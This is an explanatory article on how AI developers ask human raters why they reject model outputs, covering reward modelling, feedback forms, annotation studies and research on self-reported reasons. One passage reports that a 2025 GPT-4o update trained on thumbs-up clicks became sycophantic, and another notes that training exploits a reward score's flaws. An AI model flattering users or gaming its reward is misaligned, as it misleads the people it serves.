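# Asking Human Raters Why They Reject an AI Output

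## What counts as a rater's reason for rejecting an output

Companies that build AI systems rely on raters to judge what the systems write. Raters may be paid workers, subject experts, or ordinary users who press a button under a reply. A rater rejects an output by marking it as unacceptable or as worse than another output, and developers use these marks to train the system further or to compare it with others. Usually only the mark is recorded, so developers who want to know what the rater disliked, such as a wrong date or the tone, have to ask. This is harder than it sounds, partly because people use the word "reason" for several different things.

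### How judgements reach the model

The smallest judgement a rater can give is a single bit, thumbs up or thumbs down. Lambert describes others in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a 2026 textbook on training from human feedback. Raters may score one reply from 1 to 5, but more often they compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie and sometimes on a graded scale of five or eight points. Comparison is popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Raters can also mark a passage they dislike and supply a better one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and descriptions in comparative form.

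Developers mostly use comparisons to train a reward model, which is a model that gives any output a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the procedure. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$, the reward model computes a number $r(x,y)$. Suppose a rater compares two replies, and $y_w$ wins while $y_l$ loses. The standard assumption is that the probability of this result depends only on the gap between the two scores:

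$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If the gap is zero, each reply has a 50% chance of winning, and if it is 2, the higher-scoring reply wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly. They add a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier version, because unrestrained training against an imperfect score tends to exploit the score's flaws.

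The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A reward model fitted to comparisons therefore has no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable replies. As Lambert notes, the winning reply is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. Some rating schemes let raters record when both replies are bad. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters could choose A, B, a tie, or a fourth option for pairs in which both replies were bad or impossible to judge.

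### What a bare label leaves out

Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between replies from different models. Somebody asked who the South African president was. One reply gave only the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a current source. The rater chose the longer reply, presumably because it had the right name, but it was also more cautious and more polite, and the label fits all three explanations equally well.

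If a rater's score is a weighted sum of features, one comparison constrains only the sum over the features on which the two replies differ, and countless sets of weights satisfy that constraint. More comparisons help if the features vary separately, but a feature that both replies share drops out of the sum. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes this point by using the term "measurable preferences" for the features that differ within a dataset's pairs. If both replies in every pair give the same wrong date, no number of labels can show that raters mind wrong dates.

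In the same paper, Movva and colleagues searched seven feedback datasets for features associated with winning or losing. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare models, using headings and bold type was associated with a predicted win rate 19 points higher, and refusing with one 31 points lower. Reddit users favoured slang, while the raters in PRISM favoured a neutral, formal tone. Movva and colleagues note that these are correlations, so the features may not have caused anyone's choice. Still, a reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets would learn contradictory preferences about tone, with no record of where each came from.

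People also give the same label for different reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of picking mushrooms, where a chef cares about taste and a collector about exotic looks. If they compare a mushroom that has both qualities with one that has neither, they give the same label. Graded scales do not solve this, because a rater who marks a reply as much worse has still not said what is wrong with it. The scales do record how strong a preference is, which is useful, though *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) finds that current training methods largely ignore this information.

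OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company suspected that several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That may well be true, but the click doesn't show whether the user rejected the output because the model got a fact wrong or because it contradicted them.

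### The faulty kettle

An invented case helps distinguish the kinds of reason. A customer tells a shop that a kettle bought three weeks ago no longer heats, and asks how to return it. The shop's AI assistant sends a reply with eight features that somebody might object to. A feature is a property of an output that can be present or absent. "Present" means that the possible fault is there, so a missing order number counts as a feature. Switching off a feature means replacing it with an inoffensive alternative and leaving the rest of the reply unchanged.

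| | Feature of the reply | The same reply with the feature switched off |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong refund deadline (14 days) | The shop's real deadline (30 days) |
| B | Missing order number | Order number included |
| C | Too long | Same content, shorter |
| D | Bullet points | Same steps in ordinary sentences |
| E | Effusive apology | A brief, plain apology |
| F | Sales offer for a toaster | A neutral closing line |
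| G | No link to the returns form | Link included |
| H | Informal tone | Neutral tone |

The rater in this case always rejects a reply that has A. The rater also rejects any reply that has both E and F, because an apology followed by a sales pitch seems insincere, and accepts all other replies. Features B, C, D, G and H don't affect the decision, although a rater who had to fill in a comment box might easily mention them.

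The kettle reply uses an invented rule so that anyone can work through a method of asking by hand and check whether it arrives at A, and at E with F. Nobody knows a real rater's true rule, so nobody can be sure that a method has found it.

Real raters' preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question frames the choice, as Lambert's *Lecture 8* stresses. Some preferences may not break down into features at all. Peng and colleagues mention a person who likes footballs better than basketballs but has no opinion about bounciness, colour or size. The kettle is therefore an easy case that a method should be able to handle, but success on it doesn't show that the method will work with real raters.

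Switching off one feature resembles editing a single passage, and some evidence suggests that such edits make informative training data. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) started with replies in which annotators had marked the passages they disliked, and paired each reply with a version that improved only the first such passage. A model trained on these pairs did better than one trained on ordinary A-or-B choices. The test included only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, but the result is consistent with the idea that a label is more informative when the two texts differ in one place.

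### Quality, feature and rule

Take the kettle reply with the deadline corrected and everything else left in. The rater still rejects it. Why?

A rater who rejects a reply to a complaining customer can truthfully explain why in three ways. "It's insincere" names a quality that the rater perceived. "It has an effusive apology and a sales offer" names the concrete features that caused the judgement. "You shouldn't sell things to a customer who is complaining" names a rule that the rater thinks the reply broke. These answers are useful for different purposes. An editor who hears only "insincere" does not know which sentence to change. The features show the editor what to change, but they don't help with a reply that apologises and then asks for a five-star review, which the rule arguably covers.

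The answers also don't correspond one to one. A rater might call the original reply "unhelpful", which fits the wrong deadline, the missing order number and the absent link, even though only the deadline influenced the rejection. Raters might also differ on whether the wrong deadline breaks a rule about accuracy or one about customers' legal rights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a related distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, motivating reasons, for which a person acts, and explanatory reasons, which explain the act. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, his belief in it explains the killing, and nothing counts in favour of the killing, since she is innocent. These three kinds of reason match quality, feature and rule only roughly, but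 a rater can make a similar mistake. A rater who misremembers the shop's policy may reject a correct deadline as wrong. The stated reason is then false about the reply, though it honestly reports why the rater rejected it. The encyclopedia adds that a person may see two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. Likewise, a rater who lists both bullet points and the wrong deadline may have rejected the reply for only one of those reasons.

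Different rating schemes collect different kinds of reason, often without making this explicit. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow, raters tried to make the system break one named rule, such as the rule against making assumptions about the user. They chose the better reply in a separate task. The interface in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) has tick-boxes for two faults, leaking sensitive information and missing relevant information, alongside a preference scale and a box for a written explanation. Sometimes the employer decides which reasons count. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* told raters to put correctness first and to consider length, politeness and formatting only when replies were otherwise tied. Under that instruction, the kettle reply's bullet points could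 matter only if the competing reply was equally correct.

A rater who ticks "sales offer" has seen a sales offer in the reply, but may not think it broke a rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared these two kinds of judgement using simple invented codes, such as an office dress code and a pet policy for a block of flats, each with three forbidden features. One group of online workers said which features they saw in a picture or a short text, without seeing the code. Another group read the code and said whether the item broke it. Each of the four settings had 2,000 items, with 20 people per item in each group. Applying the code mechanically to the first group's answers produced more violations than the second group found, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothes and comments. People who had the rule in front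 of them were also less likely to say that a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features. Telling workers the setting of the judgement did not close the gap.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that annotators must already have identified why one reply is better in order to choose between two, so collecting a written reason takes little extra effort. This is plausible for qualities such as insincerity, but too strong for features of the text, because a rater can find a reply insincere without noticing which passages gave that impression. People can also be wrong about what caused their own judgements.

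### Enough for rejection, and needed for it

Even among concrete features, "the reason" is ambiguous. A feature is sufficient if its presence is enough for rejection whatever else the reply contains, and necessary if the reply would pass without it. In the original kettle reply, the wrong deadline is sufficient but not necessary, because the apology and the sales offer would still get the reply rejected if the deadline were corrected. The apology is neither sufficient nor necessary. A rater asked "would you have accepted this with the right deadline?" would truthfully say no, which could mislead a developer into thinking that the deadline did not matter.

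Features can act together, so it is useful to consider sets of features. A minimal reason set is a set of features that is enough for rejection, but is no longer enough if any one of them is switched off. A minimal repair set is a set of features that makes the reply acceptable when all of them are switched off, but not if any one is left on. "Minimal" means that every member is needed, not that the set is the smallest available, so {A} and {E, F} are both minimal reason sets.

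| Version of the kettle reply | Verdict | Minimal reason sets | Minimal repair sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight features | Rejected | {A} and {E, F} | {A, E} and {A, F} |
| Sales offer replaced | Rejected | {A} | {A} |
| Deadline corrected | Rejected | {E, F} | {E} and {F} |
| Deadline corrected and sales offer replaced | Accepted | None | None needed |

Both ideas have exact counterparts in research on explaining automatic classifiers. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines an answer to "why this result?" as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the result, and an answer to "why not another?" as a minimal set of feature values that can alter the result if changed. The paper proves that each kind of answer determines the other. Every repair set contains at least one member of every reason set, as the top row of the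 table shows. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the running example "(x1 and x2) or x3", which is the kettle rule with E, F and A replaced by variables. These methods require a classifier that a computer can analyse, whereas finding the sets for a person takes repeated questions.

The match with the formal definitions depends on rejection being monotone, meaning that adding a listed feature never turns a rejected reply into an accepted one. The kettle rule is monotone. A rater who rejects long replies unless they have bullet points follows a rule that is not monotone. For that rater, length is enough for rejection in a reply without bullet points but harmless in a reply with them.

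A reward model can match all of the kettle rater's verdicts and still misrepresent the rater's reasons. For example, it could start each reply at zero, subtract 2 for the wrong deadline, 1 for an effusive apology and 1 for the sales offer, and reject any reply that scores −2 or below. This model lowers the score for an effusive apology even without a sales offer, though the rater doesn't object to that, and a system trained to raise its score would learn to stop apologising effusively. Changing the weights would not help as long as the score only adds up the features. A reply with only the sales offer must score above the rejection threshold and a reply with both must not, so adding the apology must lower the score. A more flexible model can represent the combination, but it needs comparisons that include effusive apologies without sales offers.

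## Choosing how to ask for reasons

The form a rater fills in partly determines what a developer learns about a rejection. The table shows what an honest rater might enter about the kettle reply in seven common forms. As before, this rater rejects any reply that has the wrong deadline or that combines an effusive apology with a sales offer.

| Form | What the kettle rater might enter |
|---|---|
| Free text | "Wrong deadline. Also, don't grovel and then try to sell me a toaster." |
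| One main reason from a list | Wrong deadline |
| Tick all that apply | Wrong deadline, sales offer |
| Yes or no for every item | Yes to wrong deadline, missing order number, effusive apology, sales offer and missing link; no to the rest |
| Marked passages | "within 14 days"; the sentence about the toaster |
| A rating per attribute | Accuracy 1 out of 5, completeness 3, tone 2 |
| A corrected version | The reply with a 30-day deadline, a brief apology, a link to the form and no toaster |

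### What each form records

Free text is the best form for finding faults that nobody has listed. It is also the only one of the seven that lets raters easily explain that the apology and the sales offer were bad in combination. It takes time to write, and somebody has to sort the answers afterwards. A compulsory box also attracts filler. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier project in which requiring comments led many workers to submit unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically. Fluent text can also be inaccurate, since people sometimes explain choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

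Some designers divide the text box into steps. In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's wrong answer to a reading question and its explanation. Participants wrote down where the explanation went wrong, the type of error, a description of it, and an edit that would fix it. For the kettle reply, the four entries might be "second sentence", "incorrect information", "the shop allows 30 days" and "change 14 to 30". Participants needed six to eight minutes per explanation on average. The model, GPT-3.5, then incorporated the feedback into its explanation in only 49% to 71% of cases. Newer models would presumably do better, but people would probably still need about as long.

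Choosing one main reason from a list takes one click, and the results are easy to count. The kettle rater's answer, the wrong deadline, is a minimal reason set on its own. But it leaves out the other minimal set, the apology together with the sales offer. If the deadline had been right, the rater could have chosen only one of those two, even though the rejection would have depended on both.

A rating for each attribute records how bad the rater thinks it is, which a tick can't. But the rating doesn't identify the feature responsible. A 2 for tone could come from the apology, the sales offer or the informal style. The ratings also don't show which of the low ones led to the rejection.

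A corrected version shows the developer a reply that the rater would accept, and the rater can add any content that was missing. In the table, the rater switched off four features: the deadline, the apology, the sales offer and the missing link. Switching off the deadline and either the apology or the offer would have been enough. A correction therefore contains a repair set but often isn't a minimal one. Writing one also demands more of the rater, who in this case has to know that the real deadline is 30 days.

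### Ticking a list or answering every item

Survey researchers have found that people select more options when they answer yes or no to each item than when they tick all that apply. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 comparisons from surveys of Washington State University students, who received one format or the other at random. Students selected an average of 4.1 options from the tick-all lists and 5.0 in the yes-or-no format. In the web surveys, the yes-or-no format took about two and a half times as long.

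Haste probably explains part of the gap. On eight of the ten tick-all questions that appeared in both normal and reversed order, students who answered quickly were more likely to tick an option when it was among the first three than when it was among the last three. Slower students ticked 5.6 options on average, at least as many as people in the yes-or-no groups. This evidence is only suggestive, because people to whom more options apply also need longer to answer.

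Blank options are also hard to interpret. Smyth and colleagues point out that someone may leave an option blank because it doesn't apply, they are undecided, or they overlooked it. If the kettle rater leaves "no link to the returns form" unticked, the developer can't tell whether the rater didn't mind the missing link or stopped reading at the third item.

The extra "yes" answers are useful only if they are true. To check whether undecided people were saying yes just to be agreeable, Smyth and colleagues added a "neutral" or "don't know" option to two questions, and the new option didn't draw answers away from "yes". In a similar comparison, Pew Research Center (2019) asked 4,581 American adults about bad experiences and got estimates that were, on average, 8 percentage points higher from individual yes-or-no questions than from a checklist. Pew considers the higher figures more accurate,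 partly because people are more likely to hide something like addiction treatment than to invent it.

That argument doesn't apply well to raters, who have no reason to be embarrassed about finding a reply too long. A rater who has to consider every item may say yes to faults that are real but had no influence, as the kettle rater in the table does with the missing order number. Designers can reduce this confusion by asking separately whether the fault is present and whether it affected the decision.

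The size of the gap seems to depend on the subject. In *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options* (2025), Kaplan, Yu and Williams of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tested both formats on 1,008 people. The yes-or-no format raised selection rates by 3 points for questions about which apps people had used, and by 15 points for questions about their opinions of surveys. A reason for disliking an output is more like an opinion than a record of app use, so raters may well show a large gap too. The yes-or-no group needed about 25 seconds more for a survey that took under four minutes. Kaplan and colleagues had no true values to check the answers against, so they couldn't tell which format was more accurate.

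Pew has adopted yes-or-no questions wherever possible. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* argues that this policy is premature, at least for research on products, because a grid of yes-or-no items gives nearly the same results as a tick-all list and only separate questions make much difference. However, it puts the difference in the study by Smyth and colleagues at 0.8%, when students in that study selected 0.9 more options with yes-or-no items, from lists of 9 to 15, or roughly 7 percentage points more. The evidence that grids make little difference is therefore weaker than it appears.

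Pew Research Center reports that the choice of format barely changed which items people selected most and least often. A developer who wants to know the most common complaints across thousands of rejections can therefore use the cheaper tick-all list, preferably with the items in random order, but should ask about a feature directly to find out whether a particular rater minded it.

### Requiring a supporting passage

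Raters can also point to the text that supports their judgement. The largest experiment on this method, reported in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), concerned search results rather than AI outputs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether each of 700 web pages was relevant to a search topic. Each page received five judgements under each of three designs, or about 10,000 judgements in total.

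In the standard design, workers only rated each page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the passage design, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgement. In the two-stage design, one worker gave a judgement and a passage, and four reviewers then saw both and confirmed or changed the judgement.

| Design | Agreement between workers | Accuracy of one worker | Accuracy with five workers |
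|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 65% | 84% |
| Passage required | 0.79 | 80% | 92% |
| Two-stage | 0.85 | 85% (with one reviewer) | 96% |

The agreement figure is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when workers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Accuracy is the share of judgements that matched those of an official test collection, after the scale was reduced to "relevant" and "not relevant".

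The passage design improved accuracy by 15 points, even though the researchers ignored the passages when they calculated accuracy. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that having to find a passage makes workers think harder, and that inventing a plausible one takes as much work as doing the task properly. Both new and experienced workers did better under this design. However, the pay was the same for both tasks, so some workers may have avoided or abandoned the more demanding one, and part of the improvement could be due to which workers remained.

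The two-stage figures also need careful interpretation because reviewers of the same page all saw the same first judgement, which would push them towards agreement even if it were wrong. But they didn't simply copy it, since they corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones.

Estimates of the added time vary widely. In this experiment, workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds when they supplied a passage and 27 when they did not. In *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), marking words took about two and a half times as long as labelling alone. Participants judged film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported the label. Each person did only ten reviews, so they had less practice than Kutlu's experienced workers, and they marked words throughout the text rather than choosing one passage.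 Asking raters to mark text will probably slow them substantially at first and less once they are used to the task.

Passages work less well as reasons for some rejections. A single passage can show that a page is relevant, but not that the rest of the page is irrelevant. Kutlu's workers struggled with this. Some copied a sentence about the page's main subject, and others typed "N/A". The kettle rater has the same difficulty when an order number or link is missing, because there are no words to mark, so the form needs an extra option for missing content.

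Raters also disagree about what to mark. Sullivan's participants were almost unanimous about whether each review was positive, but their agreement on the supporting words was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement comes from where people start and stop highlighting. Under one version of the interface, agreement was 0.29 when participants were asked to mark words and phrases, and 0.38 when they were asked to mark only words. Most of the disagreement remained, so one rater's marks are a poor guide to what another would mark.

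Even imperfect passages can help resolve a dispute later. In a pilot study, McDonnell and colleagues found that their workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official judgements. They never found out why, because the official assessors had recorded only their verdicts.

### Combining forms in HelpSteer3-Preference

Large projects often use several forms at once. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from NVIDIA with 40,476 comparisons between AI replies. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Programming questions went to people with software engineering experience, and science questions went to people with relevant degrees.

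Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. They chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid. They then justified the choice in one or two sentences totaling 10 to 50 words.

Under the guidelines, annotators also rate each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. Correctness and coherence have tick-boxes for particular faults, such as incorrect information, missing key information, repetition or an unwarranted refusal. The helpfulness rating requires a longer explanation of 50 to 250 words. The kettle rater would tick "contains incorrect information" for the deadline and perhaps "contains irrelevant information" for the toaster. No box covers an apology that is offensive only because of the sales offer, so the rater would have to give that reason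 in the written explanation.

The rules for writing justifications affect what annotators can say. Each justification must begin with a set phrase stating which reply is better, and must avoid vague statements, lists and phrases such as "I think that". This produces uniform text that is easy to process, but it also encourages annotators to describe faults in the reply instead of reporting what influenced them. The guidelines also rank the criteria, and allow length to decide the choice only when everything else is equal.

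Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for keywords. About 49% contained a word related to correctness, about 50% one related to coherence, and 31% one related to length or detail. The length keywords include "detailed" and "comprehensive", which can be praise for a complete answer, so the 31% doesn't show that annotators ignored the rule about length. In the project's previous dataset, which didn't limit justifications to one or two sentences, they were more than twice as long, and the shares were 68%, 67% and 47%. The two datasets contain different questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the limit probably leads people to leave out reasons they would otherwise have given.

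The published data also omit many of the most interesting rejections. The team removed any pair for which even one annotator marked both replies as invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three annotations that agreed best, and it dropped the pair if even those three disagreed strongly. This filtering makes sense for training a reward model on comparisons, but someone studying why people find outputs unacceptable would want the discarded pairs.

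### How the question is worded

The instructions "mark the most important words" and "mark ALL the words" should produce different answers. In the kettle example, an ideal rater would mark only the deadline under the first instruction, and would add the apology and sales offer under the second. Sullivan and colleagues compared these two wordings and four others. The typical participant marked between 9% and 13% of the words whatever the instruction, and the differences between wordings were not statistically significant. The groups had only about 18 people each, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, writing "ALL" in capitals is not a reliable way to get a complete list.

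The interface made more difference than the wording. Participants typically marked 14% of the words when they could drag the cursor across a phrase, and about 6% when they had to click each word separately. Half of the people who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen", compared with 3 of the 18 who had to click. In the kettle reply, a rater who has to click might mark only "terribly" in "we are so terribly sorry". A developer could then mistake an objection to the whole apology for an objection to one word.

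A developer can also ask raters for evidence against their own verdict. Some of Sullivan's participants also marked words that pointed away from their verdict, typically 4% to 5% of the text. For a rejected output, these marks would show the developer what to keep. However, marking both sides took 3.8 times as long as labelling alone.

"Why did you reject this?" and "why did you prefer that one?" can also have different true answers. Suppose the rater compares the kettle reply with another that has the same wrong deadline but no sales offer, and picks the other one. The rater can truthfully say that the kettle reply is unacceptable because of the deadline. But the deadline doesn't explain the preference, since both replies have it, so the rater will probably mention the sales offer instead. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines require both kinds of answer. The helpfulness explanation must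 not refer to the other reply, while the justification of the preference has to compare the two. Comparative reasons alone, like bare labels, miss faults that the competing outputs share.

Eldar Shafir argued in *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993) that it matters whether people are asked to choose the better option or reject the worse one. In the best-known of his problems, people decided a custody case between an average parent and a parent with stronger points both for and against, such as a very close bond with the child and a lot of work travel. When asked who should get custody, 64% named the second parent, and when asked who should be denied it, 55% named the same parent. These figures would add up to about 100% if rejecting were simply the reverse of choosing, but they add up to 119%. Shafir's explanation was that people look for good points when choosing and bad points when rejecting,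 and the second parent had more of both.

If this were generally true, asking "which reply is worse?" would draw attention to different features than asking "which reply is better?". Later studies make that doubtful. Klein and colleagues repeated the custody problem with several thousand people in *Many Labs 2* (2018), and the two shares added up to slightly less than 100%. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people in *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021). Two problems showed a similar effect, two showed the opposite and four showed none, so the average effect was close to zero. These studies measured which option people picked, not the reasons they gave. Still, designers have little reason to expect that changing "better" to "worse" will shift raters' verdicts in a predictable direction.

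### Before, with or after the verdict

Asking raters for a reason can change their verdict. In Kutlu's experiment, workers who had to supply a passage with each judgement judged noticeably more accurately. This helps if the aim is careful evaluation, but the extra care makes raters less typical of ordinary users, which is a drawback if the aim is to learn how those users react to an output.

Thinking about reasons first can also make judgements worse. Wilson and Schooler, in *Thinking Too Much* (1991), had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the trained tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less, with an average correlation of 0.11. They probably concentrated on qualities that were easy to put into words and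 then adjusted their ratings to match.

These results are compatible. A page's relevance depends on evidence in the text, so searching for that evidence helps, but how much someone likes a jam may not depend on anything they can easily name. Asking for reasons first should therefore help a rater check the refund deadline, but it might distort their judgement of whether the apology seems sincere.

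Asking for a reason is less likely to influence the verdict if raters record the verdict first and can't go back and change it. Sullivan's participants labelled each review first and marked the words on the next screen. This works less well over a long session, because after a few outputs raters expect to be asked for reasons and may choose the verdict that is easiest to explain. A developer who wants natural reactions could ask for reasons on only a small random sample of outputs, without telling raters in advance which ones.

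Requiring a reason for only some verdicts can also bias raters towards the others. Kutlu and colleagues considered dropping the passage requirement for pages that workers judged irrelevant, since those passages were often uninformative. They kept it because workers might otherwise have chosen "not relevant" more often to save effort. A company that asks for reasons only after a rejection tempts raters to accept outputs, because accepting is the quickest way to finish. Asking for about as much work after at least some acceptances would reduce this bias.

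### Suggesting reasons to the rater

An AI system could draft possible reasons and let the rater pick one, which would save typing but could influence the rater. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how far arguments written by a model can change people's judgements. They took 100 common-sense questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. People read one or both arguments for an answer, then rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with those of other people who had seen no arguments.

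Arguments against an answer had the largest effect. They lowered the average rating of correct answers by 1.1 to 1.4 points and of incorrect answers by about half a point. Arguments in favour raised the average rating of incorrect answers by nearly half a point but lowered that of correct answers by 0.3 to 0.4 points, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. Showing both arguments still lowered the average rating of correct answers by about 0.7 points.

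Arguments against the output had the strongest effect in this experiment, and a drafted reason for rejection is such an argument. A rater who reads "the apology is excessive" before deciding may reject a reply they would otherwise have accepted. Adding a drafted reason for acceptance may not offset this effect. The experiment measured ratings, not whether people adopted the model's reasons as their own, but it would be rash to assume that they don't. It is safer to record the rater's own verdict and reason first, then show the drafts and store any changes separately.

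Suggestions may be less harmful when raters can check them. The reviewers in Kutlu's two-stage design saw another worker's verdict and supporting passage, and still corrected most of the errors. The passage came from the page they were judging, so they could check whether it supported the verdict. Palta's participants had only their common sense to judge a confident argument by.

Directing attention to a feature without arguing about it can be useful. In an October 2026 study of robot learning, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu had 12 people compare pairs of simulated movements in which a robot arm carried a mug of coffee. The participants' goals were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. In half of the conditions, participants saw a message before the comparisons asking them to focus on the feature that the software was uncertain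 about, such as the distance to the laptop.

After ten comparisons, the software had learned the goals significantly better when participants had seen the message. Participants also found the comparisons easier with the message and reported a lower workload. But some felt constrained. One wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. In simulations where only one feature was uncertain, focused answers helped early on, but the benefit then declined because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the rest.

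Merker and colleagues gave participants the goals in advance and always named the right feature. Their study therefore shows that focus helps people express a preference they already know, but not that it helps them discover one. They also named a feature without suggesting which movement was better, whereas Palta's arguments favored one side.

So for the kettle reply, "please check the refund deadline" is a safer prompt than "the refund deadline is wrong and could mislead the customer". But even the neutral prompt will make a rater notice the deadline if they hadn't already. Their answer then shows whether a wrong deadline matters to them once they notice it, but not whether it caused the original rejection.

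### Matching the form to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable form | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discover faults that nobody has listed | Free text, before the rater sees any list | Filler, and the work of sorting answers |
| Direct a complaint to the right team quickly | One main reason | Conceals other reasons that would be enough for rejection |
| Find the commonest complaints | Tick all that apply, in random order, with "other" and "none of these" | A blank may mean that the rater overlooked the item |
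| Learn whether a particular feature mattered to this rater | Yes or no for every item | A yes may mean only that the fault is present |
| Find the text that needs editing | Marked passages, with an option for missing content | Raters mark different words, and the interface affects how many |
| Compare systems on known qualities | A rating per attribute | Doesn't identify the responsible feature |
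| Obtain an acceptable output | A corrected version | The rater may change more than necessary |
| Make verdicts more careful | A supporting passage with every verdict | Verdicts may no longer resemble those of ordinary users |

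## How accurately people report their reasons

All of these forms rely on the assumption that raters know why they rejected an output. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1970s, often by changing something that affects people's choices and then asking them to explain those choices. People confidently explained choices they had never made in some experiments, but described their own priorities very accurately in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they compared the answers with.

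### Explanations from common sense

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked directly.

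Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a judgement by considering what would plausibly lead someone to it, rather than by remembering how they made it. Most people believe the quality of stockings depends on the material and not on where they lie on a table, so they look for a reason in the material. On this view, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrongly otherwise. If this is right, raters will readily blame a wrong refund deadline whether or not it influenced them, and will rarely blame a reply's position on the screen.

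People also named causes that had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students whose version lacked the description saw it afterwards and predicted much the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported. A rater in the kettle example who blames the missing order number is likewise naming a cause that had no effect.

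Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general. But they add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

Some participants may also have been right about their reasons. In one experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Cues of this kind raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs unprompted, saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. About a third acknowledged an influence when the researchers asked directly. But about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without the cue, so their explanation could have been true.

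The stocking result has an alternative explanation too. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers may have judged the pairs one after another from left to right, in which case position itself may not have been the relevant cause. A shopper who slightly prefers whichever pair they looked at last would tend to choose the one on the right, and could correctly deny that its place on the table mattered.

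Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, go further and argue that the results don't hold up once demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter wants, are analyzed. They also object to the comparison with outsiders. If common sense is right, a person who remembers the real cause and an outsider who guesses it will give the same answer, so agreement between them doesn't prove that both were guessing.

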